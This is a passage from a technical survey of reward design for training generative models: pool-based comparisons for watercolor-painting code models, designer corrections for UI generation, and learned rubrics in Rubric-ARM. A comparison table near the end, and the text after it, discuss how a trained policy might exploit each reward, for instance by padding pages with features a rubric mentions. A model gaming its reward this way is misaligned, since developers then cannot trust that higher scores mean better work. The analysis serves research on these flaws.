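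The first reward had nine parts. Model judges scored five of them (prompt adherence, recognizability, aesthetics, technique and depth), which together made up 48% of the weight. Code length made up 32%, and HPSv3, a model that predicts which images people prefer, made up 10%. Two checks on the code made up the remaining 10%.

The reward leveled off around 0.65, and every output was a flat flower with five rounded petals. Narreddi found the reason by looking at the parts of the reward separately. The five judgments correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.95, so they amounted to little more than one judgment. The length score had reached its maximum by step 30 and no longer affected training. HPSv3 was the only part that still varied much.

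Narreddi then rated 1,664 generated images as "love", "okay" or "nope", and used the 117 favorites as opponents for new paintings. The judge had previously scored each painting from 0 to 10 and given nearly all of them low scores. Now it compared each new painting with two of the favorites and picked the better hibiscus watercolor. The new painting's share of wins made up 60% of the new reward, HPSv3 made up 30%, and a code check and a length check made up 5% each.

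The next run reached 0.65 three times faster and kept improving, while the code shrank from 13,500 tokens to under 2,000. However, scores on the old and new rewards aren't directly comparable. Narreddi also changed the question, the opponents, the weights and the length rule at once, so we can't tell from the account which change helped. And each painting faced its own two opponents, so two equally good paintings could get different rewards if one faced weaker opponents.

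In September 2026, an engineer at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, published an open reproduction, described in *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv*. The engineer rated a pool of 178 model-made paintings. The judge compared every painting in a training step with the same four opponents, two favorites and two that were just okay, so that a weak policy could sometimes win. The judge's instructions listed desired qualities, such as translucent washes and soft edges.

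Three runs gave the pool different weights:

| Weight of pool comparisons | Weight of HPSv3 | Gain from better good paintings | Share of canvas painted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.03 | barely changed |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.11 to 0.23 |

The third column excludes the improvement that came from producing fewer bad paintings. Without the pool, the policy mostly learned to avoid failures, while with it the good paintings also improved, at least according to the reward. But the gains are hard to compare because the run without the pool stopped at step 60 and the others at step 110, and each run's gain is measured by its own reward. The engineer preferred the run that gave the pool the most weight, which is unsurprising because the pool represented the engineer's own taste.

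The reproduction also shows what can go wrong:

- **Sameness:** the paintings within each run came to look alike. The pool contained only hibiscus flowers, so the reward gave the policy no reason to paint anything else.
- **Uneven opponents:** one step scored half a point below the previous one, mostly because it drew harder opponents. The comparison within the group was still fair, but the reward curve was misleading.
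- **False zeros:** about 1.5% of outputs got a reward of zero because the renderer or a judge had failed. The engineer later left such outputs out.
- **The wrong suspect:** several early runs learned nothing whatever the reward. The causes were in the training settings, including a learning rate that was too low.

The prompt given to the model being trained also mattered. According to Hugging Face, a long description of the drawing library made the model use commands that didn't exist. After 200 rounds of automatic revision, Narreddi's prompt had a strict list of allowed commands and no documentation.

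A fixed pool can show progress, unlike a tournament within a group, because the opponents stay the same while the policy changes. The pool stops being useful once the policy beats nearly all of them. A pool for landing pages would also need examples for many kinds of business, or the judge would have to compare an accounting app's page with a bakery's. WebCatalyst avoids that problem by using a separate reference for each request, but its references reflect GPT-5.5's taste instead of a designer's.

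### Learning from designers' corrections

A designer who picks the better of two pages doesn't show a model how to fix either one. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested whether designers' usual ways of working produce better training data. They recruited 21 designers from a large technology company, with 2 to more than 30 years of experience. The designers estimated that they spent 33% of their working time revising designs and only 9% on anything like ranking them.

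Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, wrote 32 pages for each of about 200 descriptions. An automatic quality score selected the best eight for each description, which removed many obviously bad pages. Each designer then spent 10.5 minutes on each of four kinds of feedback. Wu and colleagues turned all of it into pairs of a better and a worse page:

| Feedback | Pages or pairs covered | How it became a training pair | Researchers agreed |
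|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | The designer chose one of two pages | 49.2% |
| Comments | 152 | A model edited the code to follow the comments, and the new page counted as better | 57.3% |
| Sketches | 181 | The same, but the designer marked places on the page, which linked each comment to a piece of code | 63.6% |
| Revisions | 64 | The designer edited the page directly, and the edited version counted as better | 76.1% |

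For the last column, six members of the research team chose the better page in each pair without knowing which one the designer preferred or what kind of feedback had produced it. Their 695 choices agreed with the rankings no more often than expected by chance.

These percentages depend on more than the quality of the feedback. Telling a repaired page from the original is probably easier than choosing between two decent pages by the same model. Nobody checked that the model's edits were improvements before counting them as improvements. Sketches may have done better than comments partly because they led to specific requests, such as larger text in one place. Comments were more often about broad problems, such as poor hierarchy, which a model may not know how to fix.

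Wu and colleagues first used the pairs to train a small reward model that scores a screenshot against its description. The page-writing model then produced about 400,000 pages, 32 for each description. The researchers trained it with ORPO instead of GRPO, making the highest-scoring page for a description more likely and a randomly chosen one less likely.

The six researchers then compared pages from six models without knowing which model had made them. The model trained on sketches did best, and the one trained on revisions also beat the original. Training on comments or rankings brought no improvement, and the model trained on rankings came last. Revisions had the highest agreement, but sketches covered almost three times as many pages. Wu and colleagues think this made up for the extra noise in the sketches.

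The study had 405 comparisons in all, only about 27 for each pair of models, so the margin of error for any one pair is nearly 20 points. The judges were on the team that built the models, though they judged blind. They saw only a screenshot of the first screen, so the study doesn't cover menus, forms or anything else that requires a click.

In a second round, the reward model trained on 181 sketched pages also improved two other Qwen models. The stronger one, Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion parameters, finished ahead of GPT-5. But even before this training, Qwen3-Coder was better than the sketch-trained Qwen2.5-Coder, so the choice of starting model mattered at least as much as the designers' feedback.

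Wu and colleagues also argue that differences in taste affect corrections less than rankings. Suppose a checkout page makes the total hard to find. One designer might add color, and another might move the total to a space of its own. Both edits can count as improvements, so the designers don't contradict each other. If they had ranked pages instead, they might have chosen different ones.

### Rubrics learned from preferences

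People's choices can also train the rubric itself. In Rubric-ARM, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, one 8-billion-parameter model writes a rubric for each prompt and another uses it to compare two answers. Both first learn from examples. Then they take turns:

1. The rubric writer stays fixed while the judge trains. The judge earns a reward when it picks the answer preferred in the data, plus a format reward for addressing every criterion.
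2. The judge stays fixed while the rubric writer trains. The writer earns a reward when its rubric leads the judge to the preferred answer.
3. The two steps repeat on new data.

Rubric-ARM trains the judge first because an unreliable judge would give the rubric writer a noisy reward. Reversing the order lowered the average score on tests of preference judgment from 74.8 to 72.4. An earlier system that learned only from examples scored 70.1, and the untrained model scored 58.9. On a separate test of writing preferences, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2 and the earlier system 60.3.

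Xu and colleagues also used Rubric-ARM as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The judge compared each answer with the policy's most predictable answer, seeing the pair in both orders. The policy's average on instruction-following and preference tests rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when the reward came from a model that reasons but lacks this kind of rubric training.

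The gains in creative writing were much smaller. The starting model scored 37.4, and the best version trained with Rubric-ARM scored 39.3. That version was trained on pairs of answers instead of with GRPO. A model trained with Gunjal and colleagues' Rubrics as Rewards scored 38.8, so learning the rubric from preferences added at most half a point.

A developer can read the rubrics, but they may not give the real reasons for people's choices. The rubric writer is rewarded when the judge's final answer is right, and a generic or mistaken criterion can still lead to that answer. When Liu and Wang trained their rubric writer in a similar way, its criteria matched experts' criteria less closely. Design preferences would make this harder because professional designers often disagree.

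### Comparing the alternatives

The table assumes a group of eight pages. The number of judge calls leaves out the work of preparing rubrics, pools and training data:

| Reward | Judge calls | What the developer can inspect | How the policy might exploit it | Whose taste it encodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rubric | 8, with one call per page | Criteria, weights and verdicts | Adding whatever the criteria mention | The rubric writer's and the judge's |
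| Round robin | 28, or 56 in both orders | The winner of each pair | Adding features that stand out beside a plainer page | Mostly the judge's |
| Fixed pool | 16, with two opponents per page | The pool and the winners | Copying what the pool's pages have in common | The person who rated the pool, as the judge interprets it |
| Designers' corrections | None, because a small reward model scores the pages | The designers' feedback, but not the reasons for a score | Copying accidental features of the corrected pages | The participating designers' |
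| Rubric-ARM | 16, plus one to write the rubric | The rubric and the judge's explanations | Repeating mistakes that the writer and judge share | The people or models that labeled the pairs |

The entries on exploitation are mostly inference, because these studies didn't track wrongly awarded credit as Mahmoud and colleagues did. Motwani and colleagues argue that comparisons within a group are harder to exploit because the opponents improve along with the policy. Once every page uses a trick, the trick no longer helps a page win comparisons. But under GRPO, a rubric item that every page passes also stops affecting training, and nothing removes the trick in either case.

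A reward model trained on users' votes, like the one Chi and colleagues built, takes about as little compute to run as one trained on designers' corrections, but it reflects the taste of a site's visitors. Error counting keeps the pointwise format and changes only the judging criteria.

None of the projects in this section tested its reward against a plain rubric on web pages. *Qwen-Image-PE* compared separate and joint scoring, but on images. Wu and colleagues compared four kinds of designer feedback, but no rubric. Adding one to their setup would take fairly little of designers' time, since each kind of feedback took about 220 minutes in total. Designers could spend the same amount of time writing and testing a rubric, and outside designers could then compare pages from the models trained each way.
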